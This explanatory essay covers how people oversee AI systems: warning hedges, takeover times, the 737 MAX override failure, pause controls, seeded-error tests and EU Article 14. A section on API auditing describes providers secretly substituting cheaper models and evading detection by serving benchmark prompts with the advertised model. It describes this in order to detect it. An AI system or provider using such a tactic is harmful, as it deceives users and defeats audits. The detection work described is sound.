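Warnings can lead people to reject the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones, so whether a warning reduces errors overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Kim and colleagues measured both effects in a 2024 experiment with hedges, which are warnings attached to individual answers. In the group with impersonal hedges, people correctly rejected 32.8% of the AI's wrong answers without a hedge and 48.0% of those with one. They also mistakenly rejected 5.2% of its right answers without a hedge and 16.9% of those with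 one.

If an AI gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, we can compare the errors people would make if none of the answers were hedged with those they would make if all of them were.

| | AI wrong 50% of the time | AI wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 336 → 260 | 67 → 52 |
| Right answers rejected | 26 → 85 | 47 → 152 |
| **Total errors** | **362 → 345** | **114 → 204** |

With the less accurate AI, the hedge prevents about 17 errors. With the more accurate one, the same hedge adds about 90, because there are only 100 wrong answers to catch and 900 right ones to reject by mistake. In general, a warning reduces the number of errors when

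*e* × (rise in detection rate) > (1 − *e*) × (rise in false alarm rate),

where *e* is the AI's error rate. The impersonal hedge breaks even when the AI is wrong about 43% of the time. The first-person hedge raised the detection rate by 8.4 points and the false alarm rate by only 3.0, so it breaks even at about 26%.

These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of an AI that was wrong half the time, and people may respond differently to hedges from an AI that is usually right. The calculation also treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally harmful. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the impersonal hedge is still worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The difference in harm may be that large when the AI misses a tumour, but it probably isn't when the AI misses an €80 refund.

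A permanent "AI can make mistakes" notice has the same problem, if people pay any attention to it. It also doesn't change when the system falls back to a weaker model. A warning that appears only after the switch wouldn't cast doubt on the stronger model's answers.

Hedging only the doubtful answers also helps. Suppose the AI gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and puts the impersonal hedge on 150, including 75 of the wrong ones. People then catch about 11 more wrong answers and reject about nine more right ones, so the total number of mistakes falls by two or three, whereas hedging every answer would raise it by 90. The gain is small because most people who would have accepted a wrong answer still accept it with a hedge, and those who become doubtful can't easily tell whether it is wrong. The bookkeeper's assistant should therefore put any hedge about the €4,200 payment beside the page that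 mentions the instalments, so the bookkeeper can check the answer by reading one line.

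## Giving people control they can use in time

A bookkeeper who decides that the assistant is wrong still has to stop the email before it goes out. A system can hand a task to a person, or a person can take it back, and both take time. The best measurements of how much time people need come from research on automated cars, which sometimes prompt the driver to take over.

### How long drivers take

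Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers in a simulator took to take control from an automated car when nothing was going wrong. The 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the car until it prompted them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 miles per hour, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who had been reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

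Most experiments report much shorter times. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average times from 129 studies, nearly all of which used simulators. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. At 30 metres a second, or about 67 miles per hour, a car covers the following distances before the driver takes control:

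| Takeover time | Seconds | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 1.9 | 57 m |
| Mean across the 129 studies | 2.72 | 82 m |
| Highest average in the 129 studies | 19.79 | 594 m |
| Slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 25.7 | 771 m |

The two longest times don't show how fast people can react in an emergency. The 19.79-second average came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and many probably saw no reason to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers weren't under time pressure either. But if a company based routine handovers on emergency reaction times, drivers might have too little time. Eriksson warned that a lead time of about seven seconds could make them swerve or brake harshly when they didn't need to.

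The averages also don't show the drivers most at risk. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than their group's average, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. A car that allowed 2.72 seconds would leave many drivers too little time.

Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the request to take over came as a sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. People supervising an AI agent are often looking at other work, which puts them in the slower group.

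### What the car does while it waits

Since no single warning period suits everyone, the rules for automated cars also cover what happens if the driver doesn't respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads at up to 130 kilometres an hour. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it must keep driving while it waits and escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system brings the car to a standstill in a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally starts no earlier than ten seconds after the first warning. After a severe failure, the system may start this manoeuvre immediately.

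At 30 metres a second, the car travels 300 metres in those ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows, it stops after another 7.5 seconds and about 112 metres. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have taken control about eight seconds after the car had stopped. Ten seconds is too short for that driver, but the design doesn't rely on it being long enough, because the car can stop itself.

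The regulation also distinguishes holding the wheel from paying attention. If a driver responds to a warning just by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This check is limited, because a driver can look at the road without realising that a lorry is about to merge.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and counted a takeover as complete at the driver's first conscious input, usually when the wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. They rejected "hands back on the wheel" as a measure, partly because the time drivers take to do this hardly varies between situations and the movement may be mostly reflex.

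In one experiment, drivers given a three-second warning took 2.07 seconds on average to respond, and drivers given a 15-second warning took 3.08. The longer warning delayed the first response by about a second but left drivers almost 12 seconds, instead of less than one, to understand the road and manoeuvre. The experiment's recommendation was a 15-second warning.

Liang and colleagues propose setting the warning period to a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In ten studies, the recommended periods implied an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They also warn against making the period too long, because a driver who sees no problem ahead may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

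### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show the danger of designers assuming that people will use an override quickly. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time. If MCAS activated by mistake, pilots could counter it with switches on the control column and then cut the power to the stabiliser's motor with two more switches between the seats. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

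Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, federal guidance allowed four seconds for this. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". MCAS could complete a full movement of the stabiliser in just over nine seconds, before a pilot who took ten seconds had responded.

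The simulator tests behind Boeing's assumption were also too easy. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had simulated the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. Pilots in the tests therefore didn't have to deal with the failure's other effects, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, all of which the real crews faced at once.

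Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that this made it harder for the Lion Air crew to respond properly. The day before, another crew had overridden MCAS on the same aircraft with the cutoff switches and landed safely, but they had help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

People can know about an override and use it, but still be too late. Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, and according to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew of Flight 302 used the cutoff switches. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel, which was the remaining way to control it. American investigators argued that the crew's handling of the aircraft had also contributed to the crash.

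A company that relies on users to press "stop" similarly assumes they will do so in time. To test that assumption, the company would have to reproduce the whole failure, including the other notifications it would set off, and measure how long people who aren't expecting it take to respond.

### What a handoff message should contain

A person who takes over from a software agent depends mostly on what the agent passes on, whereas a driver who takes over from an automated car can look out of the windscreen. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) describes a second agent that watches the first for signs of trouble, such as repeating the same action, and hands the task to a person if it finds any. The person receives the original request, the conversation, any partial results, the state of the task and the reason for stopping.

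Xu's experiment offers little evidence that this helps. The share of successful runs rose from 76% to 84%, but only three of the 517 monitored runs ended in a handoff and only one of those succeeded, so handoffs can't account for the other 43 extra successes. The list of contents is still sensible, but it leaves out how sure the agent is and how long the person has to act, which a person under time pressure needs to know.

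A useful handoff message therefore covers the goal, the current state, the actions already taken, the uncertainty, the deadline and what will happen if nobody responds. The deadline deserves particular care. *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), the first part of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, defines a handover request, or "transition demand", as one that tells the user to assume control by the end of a set period.

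Suppose a supplier replies to one of the bookkeeper's refund emails to say that the payments were instalments. The agent might then send this:

> **Paused: a supplier disputes a refund request**
> **Goal:** recover payments the firm made twice last quarter.
> **State:** the agent has sent six emails and has five left to send.
> **Already done:** the six emails asked for €510 in total. You can't recall them.
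> **Not sure:** whether the other suppliers also bill in instalments. All eleven requests assume the firm paid twice.
> **Deadline:** none. The agent will send nothing until you resume it.

The full record should be one click away.

People may not understand even a good message. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, looked at the documentation for three customer service products: Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce. All three pass a conversation's history or a summary to the human representative, but the documentation doesn't describe any check that the representative has understood it. They propose a "tested handover", in which the people receiving a task explain its scope and name the open questions before anyone relies on them to do it.

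They have not tested this with users, and they concede that someone can repeat a message back correctly without fully understanding it. Repeating messages back would also waste time on most refund queries. It makes more sense when a team takes over a long-running agent that can move money or change a live website.

### Pausing before understanding

Suppose the firm's agent is working through a much longer list and sends an email every 20 seconds. Something goes wrong, and after the alert arrives, the bookkeeper needs 90 seconds to work out what the agent has sent and why. If the alert arrives *a* seconds after the problem starts, the agent sends an average of (*a* + 90) / 20 emails before the bookkeeper is ready to decide. If the agent pauses when it raises the alert, it sends an average of only *a* / 20.

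| | Alert after 30 seconds | Immediate alert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps sending | 6 emails | 4.5 emails |
| Agent pauses with the alert | 1.5 emails | 0 emails |

Adding a pause prevents more emails than making the alert instant (4.5 versus 1.5), because most of the delay comes from understanding the problem. The difference grows when nobody is watching. If the bookkeeper is at lunch for half an hour, an agent that keeps going sends another 90 emails, while a paused agent sends none.

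The same reasoning applies when the bookkeeper notices the problem first. If they have to understand the situation before stopping it, four or five more emails will go out. A pause button lets them stop the emails before working out what went wrong, so it should take one click, with no questions to answer. It also has to hold emails already in the queue and pause any other agents working on the task.

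Pausing isn't always safe. The UN regulation requires a car to keep driving during the warning because a sudden stop on a motorway could cause a crash. An agent that stops halfway through moving payment records between two systems might leave some records in neither. It should finish or reverse the step it is on, then hold off on any action it can't undo. It can keep reading invoices and drafting emails in the meantime.

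Pausing also wastes time when the alert is false. This hardly matters for refund requests, since a supplier can receive one an hour later. But when an agent keeps an online shop running, an unnecessary pause could do more harm than the suspected mistake, so the company would need a safe, reduced service the agent could switch to.

### Pause, stop, edit, undo, take over

After a pause, the person has to choose what to do next. The controls are easy to confuse because several of them make the agent stop.

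| Control | What the agent does | What happens to finished work |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Keeps its place and waits | Stays as it is |
| Stop | Ends the task | Stays as it is, perhaps half done |
| Edit | Continues with a changed draft or instruction | Stays, unless the agent redoes it |
| Undo | Reverses earlier actions where it can | Returns to its former state, if possible |
| Take over | Waits while the person does the work | Passes to the person |
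| Return to the earlier model | Hands the task back to the previous model | Stays, unless that model starts again |

Someone who presses "stop" may believe they have cancelled emails that were already sent, so the interface should list what it can't reverse. Undo can also repeat actions outside the system. Zhu and colleagues note this risk in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents that lets developers go back to a saved point and continue from there. An agent that went back to a point before the emails were sent could send them all again.

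Switching back to the earlier model doesn't fix the weaker model's work. In coding experiments by Ganz and colleagues, a stronger model did better when it started again than when it continued a weaker model's work, so the button for switching back should offer both options. A setting that prevents automatic switching, like the one in Claude's apps, helps only with later requests.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts the ways people can intervene by how much mental effort they take. Herrmann uses "intervenability" to mean that a system gives people the full range of these options and the information they need to use them. The invoice examples below are not from the paper.

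| Level | What the person does | Herrmann's example | With the invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the AI or rejects its decision for now | Pausing automatic parking while children pass | Hold all emails |
| 2 | Takes detailed control or changes one decision | Driving past a construction site | Rewrite one email |
| 3 | Changes data or rules for the current case | Slowing down through scenic countryside | Raise the minimum refund to €100 for this batch |
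| 4 | Changes them to see what happens | Avoiding a road to see if the trip is faster | Exclude equal payments and compare the lists |
| 5 | Changes how the AI treats certain future cases | Delaying some orders until a supplier updates its warranties | Hold one supplier's refunds until its statement arrives |
| 6 | Steps into several connected processes | Delaying several appliances until the sun is out | Hold refunds and new payments to the same supplier |

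Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan actions, and no experiment has confirmed their order. The order is still a reason to put the pause first. Level 1 requires one decision, while levels 3 to 6 require the person to predict what a change will do, which people shouldn't have to do while emails are going out.

Herrmann distinguishes interventions from emergency stops and reconfigurations. An intervention is temporary, and the system stays ready in the background. An emergency stop shuts everything down, and restarting can be costly, so people avoid it and let a doubtful process run, or find a way around it. A reconfiguration changes the system permanently. Herrmann gives the example of automatic brakes in trucks. The brakes can engage needlessly when cars cut in from a slip road, so some drivers switch the system off and then forget to switch it back on. A better button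 would suspend the system briefly, restore it after a preset time and signal that it was active again.

That solution suits a safety system, which is dangerous to leave off. But an agent that takes irreversible actions should stay paused until a person restarts it, because it could do harm by resuming too early. If a ten-minute pause ran out while the bookkeeper was on the phone to a supplier, the agent would resume sending the emails they were discussing.

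Herrmann also asks that everyone affected be able to see when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control. Otherwise, a colleague could resume the agent without knowing that the bookkeeper has taken over the €4,200 case, and the supplier could get two contradictory emails.

### When overriding costs the person

An employee who has a working pause button, enough time and good reasons to use it may still not press it. Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's result only if their organisation protects or encourages that decision. One of Herrmann's examples is a system that predicts when industrial pumps will fail. Such systems often raise false alarms at first, so someone has to be willing to ignore some of them.

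An employee who can override an AI system may still have good reason to obey it. In an invented example, a system warns that a pump is about to fail, and one warning in five is correct. Replacing the pump costs €1,000, and an unexpected failure costs €3,000. Ignoring a warning therefore costs the firm €600 on average, which is less than a replacement, so the firm should usually ignore it. But one ignored warning in five leads to a failure for which the employee is blamed, while nobody complains about a needless replacement, so the sensible choice for the employee is to obey the system every time.

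Some evidence of this comes from public services. Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The reasons it gave included lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. The low rate alone wouldn't prove that staff were afraid, since they may have agreed with most results.

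Targets can discourage overrides more directly. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported, citing internal documents and former employees, that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. The company said the algorithm did not make coverage decisions. If staff had to meet that target, they had very little room to override the prediction.

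Ordinary workload targets can have a similar effect even when they aren't about the AI. A clerk who must handle 60 cases an hour has one minute for each. Approving the AI's decision takes one click, but if it takes 90 seconds to understand a doubtful case and three minutes to fill in a form explaining the override, rejecting the decision uses up the time for four and a half cases.

Removing the form would lose the reasons people give for overriding the AI, which are useful. Herrmann recommends that employees leave comments on why they intervened, so that others can judge the intervention and improve the system. But a form that appears only when people disagree with the AI makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. The firm could let the override take effect immediately and ask for a short reason later, and also ask for reasons on a random sample of approvals. It could leave the time spent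 on overrides out of the hourly target.

Managers also have to specify who can override which decisions, and support people who reject a result for good reasons but turn out to be wrong. If staff keep making the same correction, such as a bookkeeper rejecting refund requests to the same supplier three quarters in a row, the firm should change the system so that the correction is no longer needed.

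## Testing whether people notice and override

To find out whether its bookkeeper would catch a mistaken refund request, a firm has to present known mistakes and count how many the bookkeeper stops. It can't learn this just by improving its labels, prompts and pause button. Security staff who screen X-ray images already face such tests. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional threats to the images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows operators whether they caught each one.

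### How to run the test

A test of an AI assistant could follow six steps:

1. List the errors and handoffs that people have to catch, and write down what counts as catching each one. The bookkeeper's list might include a refund request for an instalment, a real duplicate that the agent left out, and a fallback to a smaller model.
2. Create seeded errors that resemble the assistant's real mistakes. Someone who knows the answer should confirm that a person could find each error from the screen and the linked documents.
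3. Add correct cases, including some that look suspicious. Otherwise, staff who reject everything will get a perfect score.
4. Keep the errors about as rare as they are in normal work, and let chance decide whether each person gets them early or late in a session.
5. Record the detection rate, the false alarm rate, the time spent on each case, and whether the person's correction worked and came in time.
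6. Repeat the test with new errors after several weeks of use.

Missing a seeded error must not cause any harm. If the bookkeeper approved a seeded email, the software would still hold it back. Staff should know that the firm runs such tests, but not when.

The fourth step is the hardest. The *TechDispatch* warns that people become less vigilant when errors are rare, so a test in which every fifth case is wrong will probably make them look more vigilant than they normally are. Even a few seeded errors can distort the result. In Lijo's model of checking, a worker catches 15% of errors when 1% of drafts contain one, but 58% when 2% do. A firm that added one seeded error for every real one could measure a detection rate almost four times the normal one. This assumes that the worker notices the higher error rate and has as much to lose from missing a seeded error as a real one. If the firm keeps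 adding errors, the higher detection rate becomes the normal one, but staff spend more time checking.

Randomizing when the error appears helps separate fatigue from carelessness, which the Claude Code experiment couldn't fully do. If everyone works a session of the same length and is randomly assigned to see the error early or late, carelessness will affect both groups about equally.

Testing whether people notice a handoff requires a different design, because participants may have nothing to reject. The firm could move half of them to a smaller model, with the label it plans to use, and leave the rest on the usual one. If the label works, the people who were moved should check for longer or open more of the later pages. At the end, the firm can ask everyone which model did the work. The answers from people who weren't moved show how often people report a switch that never happened. The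 firm can ask each person only once, because people are likely to watch the label after they've been asked about it. Eye tracking can't replace these measures, because nine pilots in the Boeing 747 study looked at the words "VNAV ALT" and did nothing.

Testers should count corrections separately from detections. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people recognised some defects but failed to fix them. A bookkeeper might likewise notice the instalment but press "stop" only after the email has been sent.

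### Why approval rates and confidence are poor substitutes

Most companies already know how often people approve an AI system's decisions, which makes the approval rate a tempting substitute for a test. But the share of decisions that people reject combines two different things:

rejection rate = *e* × *D* + (1 − *e*) × *F*,

where *e* is the AI's error rate, *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false alarm rate. Even a company that knows *e* has one equation with two unknowns. If 5% of decisions are wrong, all of these groups have the same approval rate:

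| What staff do | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject exactly the wrong decisions | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Reject one decision in 20 at random | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Reject only correct decisions | 0% | 5.3% | 95% |

The *TechDispatch* cites a real case with the same approval rate. An outside audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The *TechDispatch* says this rate raises questions about whether officers were using their own judgement, but concedes that it may also reflect trust in the tool. To find out which, an auditor would have to know how often the officers agreed with VioGén when it was wrong.

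Asking people how well they are doing doesn't reliably show whether they notice and override AI decisions. In the Python experiment, people who failed to fix a silent defect were usually confident that their code was right. Yan's three groups felt equally in control of their assistant, although one blocked far fewer unrequested actions than another. People may also sincerely but wrongly believe that they read every prompt carefully.

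### Duolingo's exam proctors

A good score on a test of skill doesn't show that someone will catch an AI system's mistakes. The Duolingo English Test is an online exam that colleges use for admissions and governments use for visas. One of its models is meant to detect "copy typing", in which a candidate transcribes a prepared text instead of composing an answer. The model flags sessions with suspicious keystroke patterns, and a trained proctor reviews the video and decides.

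ZenML's *Designing Human-AI Interaction for Critical Decision-Making in High-Stakes Testing* (2026), a summary of a talk by a Duolingo engineer, describes how Duolingo tested these proctors. The company took past sessions with no sign of cheating, inserted false copy-typing flags and mixed the sessions into the proctors' normal work. The proctors accepted half of the false flags, although they regularly scored above 90% on checks of how accurately they detected real cheating.

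Duolingo then rewrote the guidelines, without changing the model or overhauling the screen. The new version emphasised that a flag is only a preliminary alert, that the proctor makes the final decision, and that the proctor must find independent evidence in the video before upholding a flag. With the new guidelines, proctors rejected 71% of the false flags.

The rise from 50% to 71% has two possible explanations. The proctors may have become better at telling false flags from true ones, or they may have become more reluctant to uphold any flag. Signal detection theory separates these with a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

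d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of zero means people can't tell wrong decisions from correct ones. In the invented refund example, the red warning on every decision cut d′ from 2.0 to 0.4, even though it raised the detection rate.

For the proctors, a detection is a rejected false flag and a false alarm is a rejected true one. The experiment used only honest sessions, so it gives no false alarm rate. If we assume that proctors accepted 90% of true flags throughout, the false alarm rate was 10%, and the results are

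before: d′ = 0 + 1.28 = 1.28

after: d′ = 0.55 + 1.28 ≈ 1.83.

That would be an improvement in judgement. But if the new guidelines cut the share of true flags that proctors accepted from 90% to about 77%, d′ would return to roughly 1.28, and the proctors would only have become more sceptical. This could have happened, because a proctor who has to find evidence in the video may reject a true flag when the video is unclear. To rule it out, Duolingo would need to include sessions with known cheating in the same test.

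The change might be worthwhile even if d′ stayed the same, because someone could lose a college place over a wrongly upheld flag. The model's false positive rate is 1%. If this means it flags 1% of honest sessions, 100,000 such sessions would produce 1,000 false flags. Proctors would uphold 500 of them at the old rate and 290 at the new one. The true numbers could be higher, because the model's own false flags come from sessions in which the typing looked odd, and proctors may find those harder to reject than flags inserted at a moment when nothing happened.

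ZenML, which sells tools for running AI systems, notes that the improvement depends on proctors continuing to follow the guidelines, which they may do less over time. This is a good reason to repeat the test after several weeks.

The talk also gave an example of a question whose answers are hard to score. Proctors used to see "Headphones detected, flag for violation?" with a yes or no answer. A proctor who saw a hearing aid would answer no, which looked like a correction of the model even though the model had found the kind of object it was meant to detect. Asking separately whether the model identified the object correctly and whether the object broke the rules lets a tester count each kind of mistake.

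### How many people a test needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new prompt doubles the detection rate from 14%, about what the Claude Code testers achieved, to 28%. Each person sees one seeded error, and half of them get the new prompt. Companies usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the improvement is real. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

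*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 sets the power. With 14% and 28%, the top of the fraction is about 2.58 and the bottom is 0.0196, which gives 132 people per group. Other comparisons need more or fewer:

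| Detection rates to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 14% and 60% | 16 |
| 50% and 71% | 84 |
| 17% and 5% | 106 |
| 14% and 28% | 132 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |

With 12 people per group, a standard exact test would pick up the rise in the detection rate from 14% to 28% only about 5% of the time. If a study that small finds no difference, that is very weak evidence that the interface doesn't work.

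A significant result from such a study can also exaggerate the improvement. With 12 people per group, a difference is significant on the same test only if it is at least five people, or 42 percentage points. If the true improvement is 14 points, any significant improvement will appear to be at least three times its true size.

Many small studies get more data by showing each person several errors. But people who miss one error are more likely to miss the next, so showing ten errors to one person provides less information than showing one error to each of ten people. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of errors per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. With ten errors per person and a ρ of 0.2, the 132 observations become about 370, or 37 people per group. Having everyone use both interfaces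 can reduce the number of people further, because each person serves as their own comparison.

In the last of the Microsoft studies of agent traces, 12 people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each of the two interfaces. Even if we treat all 48 judgements as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 28 percentage points worse to 28 better. Small studies like this are still useful for learning how people miss errors, such as by trusting a green tick, and they can detect very large effects.

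These numbers are hard to reach if errors must stay rare. If one case in 100 contains an error, 132 seeded errors require 13,200 cases for each version of the interface. The bookkeeper, who gets one large refund request a quarter, could not complete the test. The company that makes the assistant could run it more easily, because it can show one seeded error to each of several hundred customers who have agreed to take part.

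### Does the label name the right model?

Testing whether people notice a label is of little use if the label is wrong. Outsiders have begun to check whether companies that sell access to models through an API label those models correctly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for when a provider secretly answers with a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. It describes ways to avoid detection, such as substituting for only some requests at random, or recognising benchmark questions and answering those with the advertised model. A provider could also use quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run.

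Most of these tests compare the provider's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), an auditor scores the provider's answer to a prompt and ranks it among the trusted copy's answers to the same prompt. If both come from the same model with the same settings, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of high or low ranks suggests that the provider is using a substitute.

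The condition about settings causes trouble, because honest providers add their own instructions to prompts and adjust how much randomness the model uses, often without documenting it. These changes can make an honest provider look dishonest. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two in three steps:

1. The auditor runs the provider's answers through a trusted copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each one is to that model, compared with what it would normally write.
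2. The auditor adjusts the assumed temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This removes most differences that affect every answer, as a provider's settings usually do.
3. The auditor counts the answers that remain more than three standard deviations too surprising. If there are more than an honest provider's settings could plausibly explain, the provider fails.

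The researchers tried the test on 26 services that offered one of two open models and appeared to be honest. No service had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. They then simulated dishonest providers by mixing in answers from other models. When 10% of 200 answers came from a substitute, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings, with a median of 99%. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics processor.

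With typical user settings, the test never detected one substitute, an older version of the same model served by the model's own developer, when it supplied 10% of answers, even with 400 requests. The test did much better when a different provider served the same older version, so its success depends on more than which model is the substitute. The ranking test and another earlier method detected none of the 10% substitutions when the researchers adapted them to allow for the same range of honest settings. However, these researchers also developed the new test, and the earlier methods were not designed for those conditions.

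An auditor should treat a failed test as a reason to run another. If five of 100 providers used substitutes, and every honest one had the highest false alarm rate the researchers measured, the test would flag six or seven honest providers and at most five dishonest ones. The researchers inferred from documentation and a short check that the 26 services were honest, so some "false" alarms could have been correct.

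The biggest limitation is that the auditor needs the advertised model's weights, the numbers that define it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private, so outsiders can't use the test to check whether ChatGPT or Claude answered with the advertised model. The main results also exclude services known to add their own system prompts (standing instructions to the model), as chat assistants normally do. And because the test works on a batch of answers, it can't show whether any single answer came from the advertised model.

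An outsider without the weights could test the product against a trusted source of the advertised model, using tasks on which that model and the suspected substitute perform differently. If the advertised model solves 90% of the tasks and the substitute solves 40%, 14 runs from each source would usually reveal a complete switch. But if the product reroutes only one request in ten, its success rate falls from 90% to 85%, and the auditor would need nearly 700 runs from each. An auditor who wants to know which model produced a single answer has little alternative to the company's own records.

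### What European law asks of the interface

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight. Companies must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The rule lists what those people must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't prescribe any tests, but a company could use the following ones:

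| What the overseer must be able to do | What a test could measure |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | Detection rate for seeded errors and staged fallbacks |
| Remain aware of automation bias | How much more often people make a mistake when the AI suggests it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Whether people can explain what a label or score means for a case |
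| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Share of detected errors that people correct in time |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Time to stop, and what remains half done |

An extra rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features forbids anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. If each person independently rejects 50% of wrong matches and 10% of right ones, together they reject 75% of wrong matches and 19% of right ones. The second person would catch fewer additional errors if both tended to miss the same ones, as people and the automatic check did in the Claude Code experiment. The *TechDispatch* suggests having both people decide without seeing each other's answer, so that the first decision doesn't influence the second.

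The rule is already law, but companies don't have to comply yet. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the obligations now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those built into products. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

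High-risk uses include credit scoring and decisions about education or asylum. The bookkeeper's assistant probably doesn't count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not protect the bookkeeper even after 2027.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the Act for making the company that builds a system responsible for helping overseers remain aware of automation bias. The bias occurs at the organisation that uses the system, and that organisation controls workload, training and deadlines. They argue that a separate duty to assign competent, trained overseers plausibly makes the organisation responsible too, though the Act doesn't say so explicitly.

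They also doubt that anyone can enforce a duty about awareness, because awareness is a state of mind. A company might simply tell overseers that automation bias exists, but Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest this would help only a little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it isn't enough in law either, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so companies should have to check that their measures work. But they warn that companies might overcorrect and lead overseers to reject too many correct outputs. Those overseers would score well on a test that measured only the detection rate.

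Proving that bias affected a particular case is harder. A single mistaken approval could have many causes, and Laux and Ruschemeier think recreating the conditions afterwards would usually cost too much. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to require it. The Duolingo test suggests that testing can be affordable when a company already has archived cases and staff who review cases every day. Routine testing would also give courts repeated observations that they would otherwise lack.

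Seeded errors work less well when people disagree about what counts as an error. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the system maker's fairness threshold of 80%, but an overseer might still judge the process fair. A tester could avoid part of this dispute by seeding two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and giving them different results.

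The *TechDispatch* comes closer to recommending this kind of test. It proposes "awareness checkpoints", such as simulated anomalies or short questions about the system's state. It also proposes regular outside audits of how much people rely on the system, whether they have enough time, and whether alerts are tiring them, and it calls for standard measures of how well oversight works. It offers no legal interpretation and doesn't represent the Supervisor's policy position, so nobody has to follow it.

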